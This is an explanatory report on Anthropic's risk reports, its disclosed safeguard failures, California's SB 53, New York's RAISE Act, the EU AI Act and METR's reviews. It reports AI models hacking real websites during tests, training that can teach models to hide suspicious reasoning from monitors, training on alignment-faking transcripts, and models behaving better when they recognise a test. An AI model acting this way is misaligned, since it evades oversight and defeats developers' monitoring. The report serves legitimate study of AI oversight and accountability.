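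In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic's models hacked real websites during tests that accidentally gave them internet access. Mowshowitz says the company noticed only after similar incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Even so, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium". He notes that the ratings don't seem to have strict definitions, so it is hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about how large the risk is or only about what to call it.

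Anthropic must also discuss whether its models have crossed the policy's thresholds, but it can change those thresholds between reports. Until May 2026, the threshold for new types of weapon covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, according to the August report, the models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic explains the change in its report, but a reader who compares only the conclusions of the February and August reports would miss it.

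### The eleven-month gap

The rules also require Anthropic to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from what it said in the previous report, and any Frontier Safety Roadmap goals it missed. The most serious disclosure in the August report appeared in this part.

Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the people who review misuse never saw the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the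 less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to try to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the safeguard-breaking transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, although the check would have missed anything Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

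The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which rated this risk "very low". Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed the February rating to "low". Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap when it published the report, and it concedes that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. The rules can make a company publicly correct only the mistakes it has found.

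Anthropic reported several other failures:

- A few contractors exploited a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.
- During training, it accidentally let the models' written reasoning affect their rewards, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. This can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, which the monitors rely on.
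- It repeatedly trained models on transcripts of an AI pretending to share its developers' aims, because filters meant to remove them had been misconfigured for several generations of models.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports, but disclosures like these changed his mind. He says he would not have expected Anthropic to reveal all of them, but adds that this holds only if the company isn't concealing something worse.

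### Weighing the benefits

Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. In August it cited its alignment research, its support for some safety legislation, its delay in releasing Mythos Preview, and its openness about risk. It also said that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because other companies train their models on Claude's answers, use Claude to build their own systems, and pick up Anthropic's research ideas, and because its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Anthropic concluded that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. The policy prescribes no method for this comparison. Mowshowitz, who sees merit on both sides, says the company obviously cannot be objective about it.

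Anthropic must explain more when it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what the world gains if it keeps its models running or makes stronger ones, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The August report discusses both marginal and absolute risk, but Anthropic did not need the marginal risk argument to justify going ahead because every threat was rated "low".

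### Who approves it, and what they may remove

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the internal criticism after this decision. They have to approve it only when the argument about marginal risk plays a major part.

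Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a risk report to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property or someone's privacy, or to keep dangerous information from people who could exploit it. The list is not exhaustive, and intellectual property includes any "confidential business information", which could cover a great deal. Since July, the company has had to acknowledge each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. It must also show the full report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides too much. Everyone with regular clearance received the full text before July, but they now get a version with minimal redactions.

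An August redaction shows why the brief reasons matter. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 wrote that the section was largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. It suggested describing the incident more abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the section without the incident. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, as Mythos 5 acknowledged, but without its review the public would not know that the missing material was important.

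The Trust can ask for an external review of any report, but had not done so when the August report came out. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections using private versions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

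### What other companies publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have organised their disclosures mainly around individual models. Under the framework it adopted in April 2025, OpenAI states in its system cards whether it treats a model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in improving AI itself. Google DeepMind uses similar thresholds, and in September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments. Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets numerical targets, including that a model should lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test. In these versions of their frameworks, none of the four companies promised to regularly assess the combined risk from all its models.

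METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a shared report on internal models. It assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. xAI did not participate. Because METR is an outside group, the report does not commit any of the four companies to a view of its own risk.

The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's August account of its own failed safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Until those developers report what they find, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic makes more mistakes than its competitors or just discloses more of them.

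Outside researchers have asked companies to cover neglected threats better in their risk reports. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* is about models that turn against their developers' aims after release and pass the problem on to others. The problem spreads more easily as companies give AI agents lasting memories and access to more of their systems. Redwood found only one company document that explicitly discussed this danger, an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos.

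A risk report should also give enough detail for readers to judge the tests. STREAM, a standard that a group of researchers published in 2025 for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's best performance, how well people did on the same test, and how the results support their conclusions. The August report cites a study in which AI models from 2025 made people 1.42 times as effective at biological work. Whether that is alarming depends on the kind of details STREAM asks for, such as who the people were, what the tasks involved and what help the comparison group had.

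### What a report can leave out

Anthropic's reporting rules are the most detailed any of these companies has set itself, but they omit several things a worried reader would want to know. They don't require the company to define "low" or attach a probability to it. Anthropic doesn't have to cover the threat of cyberattacks, even though cybersecurity incidents led it to change its misalignment rating. It must describe its plans for monitoring and reducing risk, but it doesn't have to forecast how dangerous its next models will be. It must share internal criticism of a report with its board, but not with the public. Readers learned that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating only because Anthropic chose to publish Mythos 5's review, which mentioned the disagreement.

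The company also does not have to state what finding would make it stop. Anthropic writes that it believes a defence should be possible against the danger that a model might plant weaknesses in code, and that it would invest what was necessary "if required". Mowshowitz asks when that would be and wants an if-then commitment, which the rules do not require.

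## What does the law make AI companies disclose, and does it make them act?

Anthropic writes the rules for its own risk reports and decides whether it has followed them. Three laws now add duties that outsiders can enforce: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act. Williams and Freund point out that all three build on safety frameworks that companies had already written. The two state laws make companies publish their frameworks, follow them and report certain incidents, but neither forbids companies from training or releasing a model that is too dangerous. The EU rules come closer to such a ban, although the company is the first to judge whether its model is too dangerous.

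California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that lawmakers would make later. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced almost the whole text and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed that date on 10 November. Read literally, the dates mean the original act was in force for about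 a week in March before the amendment postponed it.

The AI Act states its duties for the most advanced models only briefly, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act, according to the Code's opening clauses, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

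The main provisions are in AGORA's database copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The AI Act itself sets the EU fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
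| Who has duties | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What companies publish | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, as necessary |
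| What goes only to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus contact and ownership details | Full framework; a model report before release; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
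| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the most serious safety risks | No protection in the act | General EU whistleblower law, with gaps |

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to update it.

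### What stays out of public view

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages the danger from using its models internally. New York's law lists nearly the same topics but requires the description to be "in detail". The transparency report that comes with a new model can be an ordinary system card. It contains mostly basic information, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports, but large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

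Neither state requires a public account of the combined risk from a company's models, or of the models it keeps for itself. Companies send confidential summaries of the risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to any other schedule. Both states exempt these summaries from public records requests. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information as the confidential filings. Anthropic's August account of the unreleased Model 2 therefore published information that the law would have required the company to report to officials but not to the public.

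A company that follows the EU's Code must justify in its model reports its view that a model's risk is acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's own reporting rules don't require it to say what would change its mind. The Code also requires a company to estimate, in its framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. But the full documents go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

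The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline for reporting it. California and New York both count four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
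- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Someone could therefore steal the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, as long as the theft injured nobody. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters probably falls outside the definition too, because the company found no harm. When models hacked real websites during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, that would count only if they had also deceived the company in the process.

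Earlier bills would have required companies to report more incidents. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the New York act as Hochul first signed it, both gave companies 72 hours to report thefts of model weights and critical failures of their controls, if these pointed to a greater risk of disaster. The gap in the filters would plausibly have qualified.

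### Who would find out?

No official routinely checks a company's work under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

California gives fairly strong protection to only a few of those whistleblowers. A company may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send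 monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That leaves a gap, because a company can do something dangerous without breaking SB 53. SB 1047 would have protected employees in general, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

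New York's amended act has no such protections. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate website included them and required an annual independent audit, but lawmakers removed both before passing the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that neither returned in the final version. In Europe, the Code's drafters described existing legal protections as limited, and in July 2025 they recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel for people reporting AI risks.

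### The bans that California and New York gave up

SB 53 does not impose a general requirement that companies make their models safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, and the law would not require the company to reduce it. A company violates SB 53 by releasing a model only if it fails to publish the required documents or if its own framework prohibits the release.

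SB 1047 would have gone much further by prohibiting a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or from certain crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

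The bill would have allowed a developer to train a dangerous model only if it first met certain conditions. The developer would have needed cybersecurity suited to the risk, a written safety protocol, and the ability to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance each year. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a company to stop. For the most serious violations, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

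A committee of the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. The bill was meant to carry out the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing that earlier bill. In its report, as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

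New York dropped a similar ban after its governor had signed it. The original RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploying" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so the ban would have covered much internal use. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a court could order a company to stop. The amendment removed the ban and the courts' power to issue such orders, and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

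Some of the amendment's definitions are broader than the ones they replaced. The threshold for a catastrophe is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the amendment also removed language that would have made it harder to trace a harm back to the developer. But a broader definition has less effect when it only determines what a company has to write about.

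The final New York act has one flat prohibition, which bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about whether its models are safe. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. The regulator can add reporting requirements without new legislation, which California's agencies can't do, but it can't stop a release on safety grounds.

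The bans that did not become law would have made companies defend their judgement to someone else, while SB 53 only requires them to describe how they reached it. A respectable argument against the bans is that a company would have had to guess what a court might say later. The evidence about dangerous abilities is often unclear, as Karnofsky stresses, and "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars. However, courts regularly apply standards of reasonableness to dangerous products and activities.

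### Europe's test of acceptable risk

The AI Act imposes a legal duty to act, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the Code, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with the criteria it set in its framework, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

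If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the company must first reduce them, which may mean withholding the model, restricting it, or withdrawing it from the market. It must then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026, but it still has its obligations in Europe because the drafters named Claude 4 Opus among the models to which the AI Act's duties apply.

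The weak point is that companies set their own standard for acceptable risk, because the Code doesn't set one. They define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain why those tiers keep risk acceptable. Two companies with equally dangerous models could in good faith set different tiers and reach opposite conclusions.

The company does have to defend its answer to a regulator that can act on it. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that refuses. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. These powers concern models on the European market, so they would have less effect on a model that a company trained and used only internally in California.

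The Code also leaves less room than Anthropic's policy for arguments about marginal risk, because its test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Its one clear exception is that a company need not follow the security rules for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

All this depends on the AI Office having staff who can challenge a company's technical judgement. The Code's drafters thought it needed far more of them and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

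### Enforcing a promise that the company can rewrite

Both state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and they let the state's Attorney General sue if the developer breaks its own rules. Outsiders never had that power over Anthropic's early policies. It makes the promises in the framework binding in the strict sense, but the company chooses those promises and can change them.

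Suppose a company's framework states that it will not release a model above a certain threshold until outside testers have failed to break the safeguards. A new model crosses the threshold, and the testers break its safeguards. Releasing the model anyway would violate SB 53. But the company could legally amend the framework to say only that it will "consider" the testers' results, then release the model the next day. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either document. Its lawyers would probably advise publishing at once, because leaving the old promise on the website while acting on the new one could count as a misleading statement.

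The law also treats companies with strict frameworks differently from those with vague ones. If a rival's framework had only promised to "consider" such results, and both companies released equally unsafe models without changing their frameworks, the strict company would face a fine and the vague one would not. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This may be an overstatement, since SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a court might find that an empty document doesn't qualify. But beyond that definition, the law sets no minimum for what a framework must contain. In May 2026, a New York state senator introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would create one.

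Under SB 1047, by contrast, a vague safety protocol would have counted against the company. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol and whether it was worse than those of companies with comparable models. The EU Code also discourages companies from weakening their safety frameworks, because they must keep them at least "state-of-the-art" and justify each update in a changelog for the AI Office.

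So SB 53 does reward weaker promises, but only slightly. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Karnofsky's argument, a forced pause cost the company $60 million, so a company that cared only about money would break its promise and pay the fine. It also wouldn't weaken its framework just to avoid a fine. The embarrassment of being sued by the state probably matters more, and it would be worst for companies that had promised the most.

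Anthropic also separates its ambitions from its legal duties by putting them in different documents. Williams and Freund note that it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two need to differ somewhat because SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, for instance, which Anthropic's risk reports don't have to cover. But having two documents lets the company choose which of its promises to present as enforceable. An Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits SB 53's broad definition of a framework. Anthropic, which calls that policy voluntary, would presumably disagree.

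### Liability for misleading statements

Companies will find it harder to avoid the duty not to mislead through careful drafting. In both states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement, in a voluntary risk report or anywhere else, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also liable for misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. But only large developers face fines, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue can break the rule without penalty under these acts.

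Neither law punishes a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. That protection might cover the "very low" rating for known biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. The company apparently didn't know about the gap in its filters, which suggests good faith. But a court could decide either way on whether it was reasonable to publish that rating without checking its contractors' platforms.

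Both state laws leave in place older protections for consumers and investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about something likely to affect their choices, and state consumer laws contain similar rules. A company that falsely told customers it screened all traffic for biological misuse could be breaking these rules even if nobody had been hurt. New York's act does not let private citizens sue over violations of the act, so they would have to use these other laws.

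Investors in a company with public shares can sue over false statements, and over omissions that make its other statements misleading. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, they must show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. A stricter rule for documents that offer new shares to the public lets investors recover losses from the company for a materially false statement without proving intent to deceive. This makes Anthropic more exposed to lawsuits over what it wrote about AI risk in its 2026 share offering.

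None of these rules requires a company to act on what it reports. A company can lawfully disclose that its model is dangerous and still sell it. It can also drop a plan it has announced, because the announcement was not a lie if the company meant it at the time. Ratings such as "low" are opinions, and to hold a company liable for one, courts usually want evidence that the speaker did not believe it or hid facts that undermined it. The risk of liability may also lead companies to disclose less. No US law required Anthropic to publish most of its August report, and each page gave potential plaintiffs more material for a lawsuit. The exemption for honest mistakes reduces that worry in California and New York, but it doesn't apply to share-offering documents.

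### Enforcement so far, and federal pre-emption

The public has had little chance to see how well the state laws work. In California, only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and it will combine the reports and leave out the companies' names. New York cannot enforce its amended act until January, and its first summary is due a year after California's. The EU's AI Act scheduled the European Commission's power to fine these providers to begin in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

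Federal law could override the state acts before they have much of a record. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order's two main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Overriding a state law would take an act of Congress that pre-empts it, or a court ruling that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution; an executive order isn't enough. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least equivalent.

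Congress could pre-empt the state laws with a stronger federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that it could instead copy SB 53 and block states from going further. California can revise its law every year, while Congress often takes years to update a statute even when most members agree on the need. The group wants any federal law to include outside verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, American companies would still have to meet EU rules to sell there, but at home their safety frameworks would again be promises that only the companies themselves could enforce.

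## Are the companies' disclosures complete and accurate?

Risk reports and disclosure laws are useful only if companies publish what they promised and what they publish is accurate. Academics who score the companies' public documents have found large gaps. There is less evidence about accuracy, because checking a company's claims usually requires private information. The best evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to unpublished material.

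### Scores for disclosure

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate the public evidence that each company had kept the eight commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

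Wang and colleagues could give a company credit only for what it had made public, so a zero doesn't prove that the company guards its weights badly. A company can sensibly keep some security details secret, but it can name the standard it meets without helping a thief. Most of the 16 companies had not published enough for anyone to tell whether they had kept the promise.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues published in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney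 each scored 14.

The researchers changed both the index's questions and its list of companies after 2024, so the fall in scores overstates how much any one company's disclosure worsened. The index also covers many topics that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as where training data comes from, so a company could score poorly and still write a good risk report.

### Missing and late system cards

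System cards make a simpler test, since a company either publishes one with a new model or doesn't. In 2025 several leading developers didn't.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). The company also said it had already tested the model for safety.

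OpenAI took about as long to publish a card for its deep research tool, which it launched in February 2025. It released GPT-4.1 in April without a card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

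Some of these explanations are reasonable on their own. GPT-4.1 was probably not much more dangerous than models OpenAI had already described. But each company decided for itself which releases needed a report, and people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 before they could read about the risks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has limited this discretion by requiring a transparency report with each new frontier model. Calling a model experimental would now be a poor defence for not publishing a report, but a company could still omit one for a model below the law's computing threshold, because the law doesn't count it as a frontier model.

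### What METR could see at Anthropic

A card published on time can still contain errors. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents between October 2025 and November 2026, along with a broader assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The first two reviews examined sabotage risk reports, the forerunners of today's risk reports. Those earlier reports covered the risk that a particular model might act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe.

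| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over what the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal critique, a checklist of answers, one formal employee interview | Reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing; made small cuts to its own report |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, an internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Made five marked cuts to its own report |
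| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February risk report | Some unpublished evidence, part of it from earlier projects | Made no marked cuts for METR to assess, but left much of the evidence unpublished |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Could veto the review or redact any part of it; did neither |
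| 5 November 2026 | Automated research section of the August risk report | The private version and extensive internal data | Could redact anything that was not already public |
| 5 November 2026 | The pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data over eleven weeks and about 15 interviews | Had the same right, and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR was fairly suspicious in the first review. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the review's conclusions would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Because a company could give false answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had done only one such interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched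 the company's answers, which remain unpublished.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It also thought the redactions, mostly technical details about training, struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's commercial interests and the public's interest in knowing. METR's main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 would have to work out any deceptive plan in its written reasoning, where people could notice it. METR thought training might make a model behave deceptively by something like instinct, without writing anything down.

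### Errors that outside questions exposed

The first review also improved the report. Anthropic initially told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide suspicious thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the same kind of training error had happened again in newer models.

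METR also helped to correct Anthropic's account of the incidents in which its models hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agent missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found the missing transcripts, which showed a fourth incident, from January.

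*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An automated first pass went through roughly 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, though Anthropic was still using its own model to search its own records. The company seems to have noticed that its first search was incomplete because it was preparing the files for someone else.

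Neither error looks deliberate. Anthropic's internal checks missed both, and they were found because an outsider asked for something specific. An ordinary reader of a risk report has no way to make such a request.

### Sound conclusions, weak arguments

In its next two reviews, METR again accepted the conclusions but was harsher about the reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". That rating rested partly on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was "uncertain" about this claim because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. It also thought Anthropic had given little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR doubted would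 catch a worrying new ability.

Another mistake probably made a model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when instructed to. It later told METR in private correspondence that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments, which seems reasonable.

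METR was more critical in its May review of the February risk report, concluding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

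METR eventually agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field of research. The March review relied on similar evidence: METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is a good reason to believe that a released model is safe, but it can't help a company decide whether to release a model because it only becomes available afterward.

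The two reports also withheld information in different ways. The March review covered five redactions, each with a footnote, so readers could at least see that something was missing. Four were labeled "intellectual property", though METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, a minor discrepancy. The February risk report had no redactions for METR to assess, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

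### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

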